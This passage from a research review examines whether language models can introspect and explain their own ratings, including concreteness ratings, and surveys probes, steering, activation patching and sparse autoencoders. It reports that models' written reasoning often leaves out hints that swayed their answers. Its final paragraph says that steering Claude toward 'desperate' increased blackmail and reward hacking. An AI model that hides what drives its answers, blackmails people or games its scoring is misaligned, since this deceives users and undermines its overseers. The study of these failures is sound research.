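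A similar gap could exist for word ratings. A model that has learned Brysbaert's definition of concreteness can give it as the reason for rating *hope* a 1, whichever of the five candidate mechanisms produced that rating. One sum in one small model doesn't show how often explanations are wrong, but it shows that a model can reach a correct answer by a process other than the sensible one it describes.

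### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. For example, someone can know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. The corresponding question for a language model is whether its self-reports contain anything that an outsider couldn't work out from the same text.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a case in which a model's report about itself apparently didn't come from introspection. The model had correctly identified its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. In later tests, however, it generally reported a low temperature whenever the prompt had asked for a factual sentence, and a different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well.

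Song and colleagues tested for privileged access by comparing models' prompted answers about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to strings. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because similar models tend to agree on everything and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right would show little difference.

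The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Correlations with the probabilities of nearly identical models were not significantly different, and correlations with those of unrelated models were only about 0.03 lower. After an adjustment for how similar the models were, answers matched the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also gave no sign of privileged access. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words so that models couldn't agree just by finding the right answer.

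This is good evidence that those 21 open models lack privileged access to their own string probabilities. Song and colleagues allow that larger closed models might do better, but couldn't test them without their probabilities. A concreteness rating may also depend on other internal information, which a model might be able to report.

*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more positive conclusion, because its models, after fine-tuning, predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were. The models could also have succeeded more simply, by working out the answer internally and then reporting some property of it. That would explain why they did badly when the answers were long. A model could predict in this way that it will rate *hope*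 as 1 without having any information about why.

The same study found that models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would influence their own answers. This task is closer to explaining a rating, because both involve identifying what causes an answer.

### Injected concepts

The strongest evidence for introspection comes from experiments that change a model's activations and check whether its reports change too. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. The difference represents something like "all caps". Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that it could have inferred the concept from.

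Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that even a successful report can contain invented details. For instance, the model described the thought as overly intense, but there was no evidence that this detail was grounded in its internal state.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how open-weight models detect injections. Under the standard prompt, Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection when there was none. Some features in the layers after the injection responded to it and suppressed later features that otherwise produced the answer "No". Before instruction tuning and related training, the model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one, so it wasn't detecting them.

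Models may also detect more than they report. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to that state.

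Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results don't yet establish introspection in a strong sense. They first re-examined studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input's word embeddings did at least as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal states.

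Singh and colleagues accept that injection experiments require such access, but question what the models detect. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulated text, the models still failed to distinguish these prompts from injections. They may have detected that something was unusual, not that someone had changed their activations.

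The circuit in Gemma fits this reading, since its first stage responds to disturbances in many directions. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude models, which are closed. The dispute is also about noticing an added concept, which is simpler than explaining a rating. Even if Claude can notice that someone has added *bread* to its activations, it may not be able to identify which of its ordinary activations led it to rate *hope* as 1.

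### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to an explanation of a rating in closed models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For Macbeth, for instance, the models chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each character weighed the attributes differently, using random weights that never appeared in the training data. The team then estimated the weights from each model's new choices, and asked the model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute.

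| Correlation between reported weights and those estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so common sense can't explain the later accuracy. For the last row, the team tested each model on characters whose correct reports the model hadn't seen. The extra training also improved reports about preferences the team hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

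A closed model's self-reports can contain information about what influences its answers. But the attribute weights describe how choices change with the attributes, not the internal steps that lead to a choice. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on choices might have taught the models to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to describe themselves accordingly. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that researchers use self-reports as hypotheses to investigate.

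*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some evidence that self-reports can follow behaviour more closely than this. Its models were trained on fixed explanations while their behaviour drifted, yet their self-explanations matched the new behaviour better than the fixed explanations did.

### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that a model writes after giving a rating can't have influenced that rating. Reasoning written before the rating can influence it, but can still leave out other influences.

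Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular option is correct. They then check whether the hint appears in the reasoning in cases where it influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biased prompts could sway models' answers without any acknowledgment of this in the reasoning, which those models wrote out only when asked.

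Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that these models acknowledged some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases. They still did better than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely mentioned what had influenced them, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

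*Lie to Me* (2026) gives more recent figures, for 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to about 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A version of Claude Sonnet judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A different scoring method lowered one OLMo model's rate from 81% to 72% and raised DeepSeek's from 90% to 98%. Since the hints and scoring methods also differ between studies, it is hard to say how much models have improved since 2025.

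Hints are also a relatively easy case, because they are in the prompt and the researchers know what to look for. If a partly memorized norm influenced a rating, the prompt would contain no sign of it, and a researcher reading the reasoning wouldn't know that anything was missing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also describes a study that used probes to show that models can settle on an answer early and still keep writing reasoning.

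Researchers could adapt the hint test to word ratings by adding a line to the prompt, such as "another rater gave this word a 4". They could then measure how far the ratings move and how often the model's reasoning mentions the line. If the company lets users see the reasoning, this would show how much it omits for that model and prompt.

### GPT-4's explanations of its similarity ratings

When Marjieh and colleagues studied similarity ratings for colours and sounds, they also asked GPT-4 to explain its judgments. It mentioned brightness in 36% of its explanations for colours, hue in 35%, and articulation in 78% of its explanations for consonants. Thirteen of the tone comparisons involved frequencies in a 2:1 ratio, and GPT-4 correctly referred to the octave in 10 of them.

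Marjieh and colleagues correctly conclude that the explanations fit the pattern of the ratings. But GPT-4 could have written the same explanation whatever had determined its rating, because the frequency ratio is visible in the prompt and the term for it, "octave", is in any music textbook.

The researchers learned more by changing the input. To find out which information GPT-4 needed to compare colours, they replaced the colour codes with colour names, images of the colours, or words that people associated with them.

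| Input for each colour | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Colour code | 0.84 |
| Colour name | 0.79 |
| Image | 0.77 |
| Words people associated with the colour | 0.53 |

GPT-4 can't do arithmetic on colour codes it hasn't been given, so the result for names shows that such arithmetic isn't necessary for good similarity ratings. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 did no arithmetic when it had the codes. Similarly, the result for associations shows that they contain useful information about colour, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 uses them when it compares two codes.

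These controls support a claim about which inputs are sufficient for ratings that resemble people's. Marjieh and colleagues go further, saying that the controls shed light on the "underlying mechanisms" and locating these partly in associations between words. In a separate experiment on colour names, GPT-4 divided blues and purples differently in Russian and in English, much as speakers of the two languages do. The team left open whether the language changed how the model represented the colours or the model attached different names to the same representation.

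### From an explanation to evidence

An explanation is more useful when it yields a testable prediction. Suppose a model's explanation is that it weighs all the senses equally when rating concreteness, as Brysbaert's instructions imply. A researcher can have the model rate several thousand words and use regression to estimate how strongly the ratings depend on each of the Lancaster sensory scales. If they depend mostly on sight and touch, as the human ratings apparently did, the explanation is wrong about the model's behaviour and probably comes from texts about concreteness.

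If the weights given in a model's explanation match those estimated from its ratings, the explanation is accurate. The researcher should then prompt a second, similar model to predict the first model's weights. If its prediction is equally accurate, the first model may have had no special information about itself. Both tests can be run on a closed model, but neither shows that the explanation and the ratings have a common cause.

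*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) developed a test for that with an open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, trained to make choices for characters in the same way. Early in training, the model's choices fitted the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training included no reports.

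Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. To test this overlap causally, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of the fully trained model's behaviour.

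The scores overlapped, so the test can distinguish groups of models better than it can judge a single model. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, perhaps because their reports were correct for unrelated reasons. The preferences were also much simpler than whatever determines a concreteness rating.

For *hope*, the equivalent check would start from the reason in the model's explanation, that nobody can see or touch hope. A researcher would look for the activations that carry this information and change them. If the rating rose and that reason disappeared from the explanation, while comparable changes to unrelated activations affected neither, that would be good evidence that the same information had shaped both the rating and the explanation.

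## What access to weights and training data makes testable

An ordinary interface doesn't let a researcher change the activations behind a model's rating of *hope*. Further tests depend on what other access the model's owner provides.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities or activations. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data and code.

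*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same black-box, grey-box and white-box categories for safety tests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box only if outsiders also choose how to score the model's errors, and otherwise as grey-box.

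| Access | Category | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text output | black-box | Does the model agree with people on words that nobody had rated? | Does the rating of *atom* come from imprecise recall or from generalisation? |
| Log-probabilities | grey-box | Was 4 almost as probable as 3 for *atom*? | What made 3 more probable? |
| Fine-tuning | grey-box or white-box | Do 2,000 human ratings improve the model's ratings of other words? | Did they add information about words, or teach the model to use the scale? |
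| Activations, read only | grey-box | Do a word's activations predict its norm? | Does the model use that information to rate the word? |
| Weights, with freedom to change activations | white-box | Does the rating change without that information? | Did the training data contain the norms? |
| Training data | outside-the-box | Did the data contain the norms, and in how many copies? | Did those copies affect the rating of *atom*? |

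An owner could allow most white-box tests without releasing the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, outsiders run their own analyses through the owner's service but can't copy the model. With a service that only returned activations, researchers could predict norms from them. To test whether the model uses that information, they would also need to send back altered activations and have the model continue from those.

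Companies have reasons to hesitate to grant this access. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size, and that activations and gradients (gradients measure how the output responds to small internal changes) could help outsiders reconstruct parts of the model. They think secure interfaces and contracts can probably keep these risks low.

Even full access to a model's weights doesn't reveal what was in its training data, because the weights are billions of numbers with no list of the documents that shaped them. The model's owner could let researchers search the data without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues include such "controlled querying" in their most complete level of disclosure.

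Many purposes don't require access to weights and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need black-box access at the very least, but often don't need full access to how a developer built a system. Evidence from queries is clearly about the system's own behaviour, and the same test works for any model, whatever happens inside it. Validating ratings as proxies doesn't require weights or training data either, though log-probabilities are a useful extra.

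### Linear probes

Let *h* be the list of activations for a token at one layer, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe predicts a word's norm from this list:

predicted rating = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 1, and b = 2.5, the prediction is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. These weights belong to the probe. Fitting adjusts them to bring the predictions close to the norms of a set of training words and leaves the language model unchanged.

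With 4,096 weights and 2,000 training words, a probe can usually fit the training norms perfectly, even if they are shuffled among the words. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on words it was not trained on.

A probe's training and test data have to be split by word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well just by memorising word identities, which helps whenever the same word appears in both sets. This matters for Ghosh and Jiang's probe, whose predictions correlated with Brysbaert's norms at 0.98 when the prompt contained only a noun. They had collected up to 20 sentences per noun, so if they split the data by sentence, the same nouns would have been in both sets. If individual ratings of a noun have a standard deviation of about 1, the noise ceiling with 25 raters is also about 0.98,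 so the probe did about as well as a perfect predictor could.

Another way to check a probe is to use a control task, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first probe's success is little evidence that the activations encode the property being studied. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that probes seemed to read an object's colour from the activations of six models, but the control probes matched or beat them every time. Control tasks are most useful when the same words appear in the training and test data, because no probe can predict random labels for words it wasn't trained on.

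*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model, the input fixes all the activations, so they can't contain information that the input lacks. A sufficiently flexible probe could recognise the word *hope* from its activations and compute the word's concreteness itself. A linear probe's success is more interesting because it means the information is easy to read, though the language model may still not use it.

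### Removing a direction

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher can delete it and check whether the ratings get worse. Let *u* be the direction for concreteness, scaled to a length of 1. The edit is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Here u·h is the word's position along the direction. The edit sets this position to 0 for every word and leaves anything at right angles to *u* unchanged. The model then continues its computation from h′. A gentler version sets every word to the average position instead.

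The removal should be complete, so that a newly trained probe can no longer find concreteness, and selective, so that unrelated information stays intact. If the ratings get worse under these conditions, the model was using the information. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes "backup" behaviour in networks as a known difficulty for this kind of analysis.

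### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. Suppose a model rates *table* 4.9 and *hope* 1.3, and the rating of *hope* rises to 4.1 when it receives some of the activations for *table* (the figures are invented). The patch has transferred this share of the difference:

(4.1 − 1.3) / (4.9 − 1.3) = 0.78

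To find where their models tracked reshuffled objects, Li and colleagues used the same formula with differences in log-probability instead of ratings.

Patching shows which activations carry the difference between two runs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France. This can show what makes the model answer *Rome* instead of *Paris*, but not what makes it answer with a city, because both prompts call for one. Similarly, patching between rating prompts for *table* and *hope* can't show why the model answers with a number from 1 to 5.

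Moving *hope* to the position of *table* along the concreteness direction, while leaving the rest of its activations unchanged, is more informative than copying all the activations for *table*. Those activations carry everything the model has computed about tables, so copying them should change the rating whatever mechanism produces it.

### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations:

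h′ = h + αu

α sets the strength and sign of the push. Ghosh and Jiang used 40 for more literal rewrites and −40 for more figurative ones. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, since a large enough push may affect the output by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features without labels. It rewrites a word's activations as

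h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is how active the feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing *h* accurately with few active features. For *bicycle*, these might include one for vehicles and one for solid objects. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at which inputs activate it most.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, and there may be no single feature for the property being studied.

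When a researcher searches many features for the one that best matches human ratings, the match may be due to chance. With 16,384 unrelated features and 100 words, the best match would still correlate with the ratings at about 0.4. The researcher should therefore choose the feature using some words and report its correlation on others. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) matched features in two Gemma 3 models to human ratings and treats its results as exploratory.

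| Method | What a positive result shows |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe | The information is present in a form that is easy to read |
| Removing a direction | The model uses the information, if the edit left other information intact |
| Activation patching | The copied activations carry some of the difference between two ratings |
| Steering | The direction can influence the ratings |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature is present; showing that the model uses it takes an intervention |

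A model can contain much information that it doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the 100 features most aligned with the probe to the 100 that most affected the model's choice between *True* and *False*. Only 12 features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features found only on the probe's list changed 6% and removing random features changed 1%.

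The 27% is partly a result of the selection method, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The features that mattered only to the probe therefore had some effect on the answer, but much less than their weight in the probe suggests.

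### A design for concreteness ratings

These methods could be combined to study how a model rates concreteness. A fully open model such as OLMo 3.1 would suit this study because its last step requires the training data.

The researcher first checks that the model gives sensible ratings, using weighted means computed from the log-probabilities. Some of the words should have no published norms, so the researcher has to collect new human ratings for them. If the model's ratings barely correlate with people's, there is little to explain, and the researcher needs a larger model or a better prompt.

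Researchers must also choose which token's activations to probe. Ghosh and Jiang used the last token of a prompt that asked for a concreteness rating, since a language model processes text from left to right and its activations at the noun can't reflect later context. But at the last token, the model is about to produce its answer, so a probe there may detect the upcoming rating rather than a property of the word. If the word comes before the question, the activations at the word can't depend on the question. Comparing probes at the two positions would show whether the information is present when the model processes the word or appears only when it is about to answer.

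The researcher then trains the probe on some words and tests it on others, keeping related words such as *useful* and *usefulness* in the same set. Frequency, length, word endings and part of speech need controls, because a probe could partly predict the norms from these alone. In Brysbaert's norms, according to Ghosh and Jiang, nouns average 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49. Their figures imply that a probe that detected only part of speech would correlate with the norms at about 0.43. The researcher should therefore predict the norms from these simple properties first, and attribute only the improvement to the activations. Words such as *harness* and *truth*, whose form is misleading, make a good extra test.

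To see whether the model uses the direction, the researcher removes it and collects the ratings again. The information can spread from the word to later tokens, so the edit should cover those tokens and several layers. Removing a direction for another real property, such as frequency, is a better comparison than removing a random direction, because removing one random direction out of several thousand usually changes very little. The edited model should also still answer with valid numbers, since a damaged model would give worse ratings too.

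A researcher can use valence ratings to check whether removing the direction affects concreteness ratings selectively. If concreteness ratings get much worse but valence ratings don't change, the edit has probably not just damaged the model's knowledge of words in general. Concreteness and valence may be related in some sets of words, so the researcher should choose a set in which they aren't.

The patching step moves *hope* to the position of *table* along the concreteness direction. The concreteness rating for *hope* should rise, while its valence rating should stay the same. Because *hope* and *table* differ in many ways besides concreteness, the researcher repeats the step for several hundred word pairs, moving each word to the other's position.

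Reversing the scale, so that 1 means very concrete and 5 very abstract, makes the test stricter. The rating of *hope* should then fall if the edit has changed what the model treats as the word's concreteness, but not if the edit merely makes the model more likely to say 5. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used a similar check on other tasks. When they changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse.

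The last step is to search the training data for the norms. A single match, such as *atom* next to 3.34, could be a coincidence, but twenty words in a row with their published means could not be. The search should cover the instruction-tuning data, other published norms and different file formats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists OLMoTrace, which looks for word-for-word matches, among the tools for tracing text back to training data.

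The researcher could test whether the table affected the ratings by comparing versions of the model saved before and after it was trained on the table, if the developer has published them along with the order of the data. An improvement limited to the words in the table would point to memorisation. Training two small models, one with the table and one without, would be a cleaner test, though the result might not hold for a large model. If a search of the training data doesn't find the table, stored norms become much less likely, but the search could have missed the table in another form.

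### What each candidate mechanism predicts

Before examining their models, Li and colleagues listed the methods a model might use to track reshuffled objects and predicted the probing and patching results for each. Researchers can do the same for the five candidate mechanisms behind concreteness ratings. The predictions below assume that stored norms are exact and that the direction doesn't depend on word form.

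| Mechanism | Removing the direction | Patching | Corpus search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored norms | Little change for words that have norms | Moving *hope* along the direction does little | Finds the norms |
| Comparison with anchors | Ratings get worse if the comparison relies on the direction | Moving the example *blackbird* changes the ratings of other words | No prediction |
| Internal direction | Ratings of all words bunch together | Moving *hope* to the position of *table* raises its rating | No prediction |
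| Surface cues | Little change | Copying the activations for the ending *-ness* lowers a word's rating | No prediction |
| Rater prediction | No prediction of its own | No prediction of its own | No prediction of its own |

A patch can change only an example's position along the direction. Prompting can't do this, because replacing *blackbird* with another word also changes the example's other properties. If the patch shifts the ratings of other words, the model is comparing them with the examples, even if it also relies on the direction.

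Rater prediction implies no distinct test results because a model could predict people's ratings through any of the other four processes. If the model has stored the norms only roughly, the first two tests could favour an internal direction, but the corpus search would still find the norms.

### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Editing a model's activations can put it into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Suppose two activations always lie on a circle of radius 1, so that natural pairs include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes, copying single coordinates in this way will eventually create unnatural states. It also finds such states with other common methods, including sparse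 autoencoders.

Steering sometimes does obvious damage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly suppressing three features at once led a Qwen model to write "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". The damage is harder to spot when the output looks normal. Shih and colleagues steered two models to carry out tasks such as translating from English to Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the models' activations when they were and weren't doing the task naturally. Vectors scaled down to that size had almost no effect.

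Copying the models' own natural activations at that one layer had almost no effect either, so successful steering hadn't recreated the model's natural state there. Those activations may still matter, since the information may be spread over several layers or tokens. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it is unclear how common this result is.

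Even an edit of a reasonable size can mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues replied that this may not happen often in practice. Here, the risk is that moving *hope* along the direction changes its rating through a pathway that plays no part in ordinary ratings.

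Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. They can keep each edit within the range seen across real words, so *hope* moves no further than the position of *table*. They can replace activations with ones from other real prompts instead of setting them to zero. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along the curved path that natural ones follow instead of in a straight line.

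Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that passes a demanding test. They trained models to update a hidden value step by step, then changed the value partway through. The model applied the next step to the edited value in 80% of cases for one version of the task and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next step, the result changed accordingly. Reversing the scale serves the same purpose in the concreteness design, but it is less conclusive because nobody knows exactly how a model turns concreteness into a rating.

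### Several explanations for the same circuit

A circuit is the set of components in a network that produce a particular behaviour. Once researchers have found a circuit, more than one account of what it computes may fit. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* mentions a more extreme finding, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them is flexible enough. A simple translation, such as a single direction, is therefore better evidence than a complicated one.

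Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by asking only whether two networks work in the same way. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They turned each program into 100 different networks, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' activations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks that sort in different ways averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. Differences in method can therefore show up in the activations even when the answers are nearly the same. But the comparison doesn't identify the method, and its results are much easier to check when the researchers wrote the programs themselves.

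Researchers usually address this difficulty by combining methods that have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues used probes, patching, patterns of errors, attention (which tokens the model draws on) and the course of training. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a hypothesis that has to predict something new. In the concreteness design, the researcher could choose the direction, layer and size of the edit on one set of words, then write down how far the rating of each remaining word should move before making the edits. A wrong explanation could still pass by luck or because it is nearly right, but only if several hundred predictions were roughly correct.

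These steps would not rule out every rival explanation. Concrete words also tend to be easy to picture, so a direction for imageability would produce much the same results in every step so far. To separate the two, the researcher would need words that people rate high on one scale and fairly low on the other, and would have to check which of the two ratings the edits change more. The researcher could look for such words in the Glasgow norms, which include both scales, but there may not be many.

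## What studies of model internals have found, and what carries over to closed models

Nobody seems to have published a complete study of how a language model rates concreteness, with probes, interventions and a search of the training data. But in 2026 several teams did parts of such a study, mostly on emotion and mostly in open-weight models. Their results show fairly well what information about words models contain, but reveal much less about how they turn it into a rating.

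### Rating a property and mentioning it

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou gave 21 models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the listing task, a model listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun* as example answers for *sympathy*. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people can sense (*hug*), social things (*friends*), internal states (*joy*) and associations that are only verbal (*sun*).

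For each noun, the team calculated the share of answers in each category and correlated the models' shares with people's. The highest correlation, averaged over the four categories, was 0.38 (for Llama 3.1 70B), whereas the team estimated that the shares from two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. About a third of people's answers were internal states and a quarter were associations, compared with 14% and 45% of GPT-5.4's answers.

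In the rating task, the models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, each with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.87 between the ratings of two groups of people.

The two tasks used different sets of words, and only the rating task included concrete ones. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore compared the tasks again on the 93 nouns and three categories they shared. On average, the models reached 78.4% of the correlation between groups of people for rating, but only 31.8% for listing. These percentages treat the correlation between groups, which is the reliability of the human data, as the ceiling. If the square root of that reliability is used instead, the models still do much better on rating, at about 67% compared with about 31% for listing.

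Other prompts didn't close the gap. Asking for 12 answers, or for whatever an ordinary person would think of, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.27 to about 0.35 but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. Instruction tuning may account for some of the gap, since the base version of Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 and the tuned version 0.36 with the same prompt. But the base models needed extra examples to do the task at all, and the choice of examples shifted their answers.

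Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover properties such as emotion when a question names them, but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. Their second listing experiment doesn't really support their further claim that this gap is specific to abstract concepts. The models' best correlations in that experiment were 0.37 for abstract words and 0.53 for concrete ones, while people reached 0.92 on both.

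A model that rates *sympathy* as closely related to emotion may therefore describe it without mentioning any emotion.

### Features that track human ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to study the internals of two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They took sentences that ended in one of 425 nouns, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active when Gemma was about to produce it. This gave them a set of candidate features, and they checked how closely each one's activity followed people's ratings of the 751 nouns.

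For most of the 14 scales, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, though the correlation was weaker for space, quantity and time. On some scales, the best feature correlated with human ratings more strongly than the model's own ratings did, which suggests that the model contained information its ratings did not reflect. Chance can't explain these correlations, since across 751 words the best of a million unrelated features would reach only about 0.2.

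The team measured the features while Gemma was about to list properties, not while it was rating words. The correlations therefore don't show whether the same features are active during a rating, or whether the model uses them to produce it.

The researchers also used the listing task when they steered the 4B model, fixing one feature at a time at a high value. The share of answers in the target category rose by 14.7% for the social feature, 9.4% for internal states, 5.3% for the senses, 4.7% for movement and 1.7% for magnitude. They treat this as a check on their labels for the features, not as evidence of how the model normally works. Some labels fit only loosely. One feature that tracked ratings for the senses responded mainly to food, and one that tracked ratings for time responded to advantages and setbacks.

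The paper lists further limits. The two Gemma models belong to one family and share training data, so other models may not have similar features. The lack of a feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. The study also relied on language models to sort the listed properties, although replacing the main model with human coders changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

### A valence axis inside Claude

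Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. According to Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, they started from 205,200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged Claude's activations over the stories about that emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

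The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Unpleasant emotions lay towards one end of the first axis and pleasant ones towards the other. For the 45 of the 171 emotions that had human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

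These correlations show that Claude's activations contain information about valence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises causal tests by the same team. Steering Claude with the vector for "desperate" increased how often it used blackmail or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Steering with the vector for "calm" reduced both.

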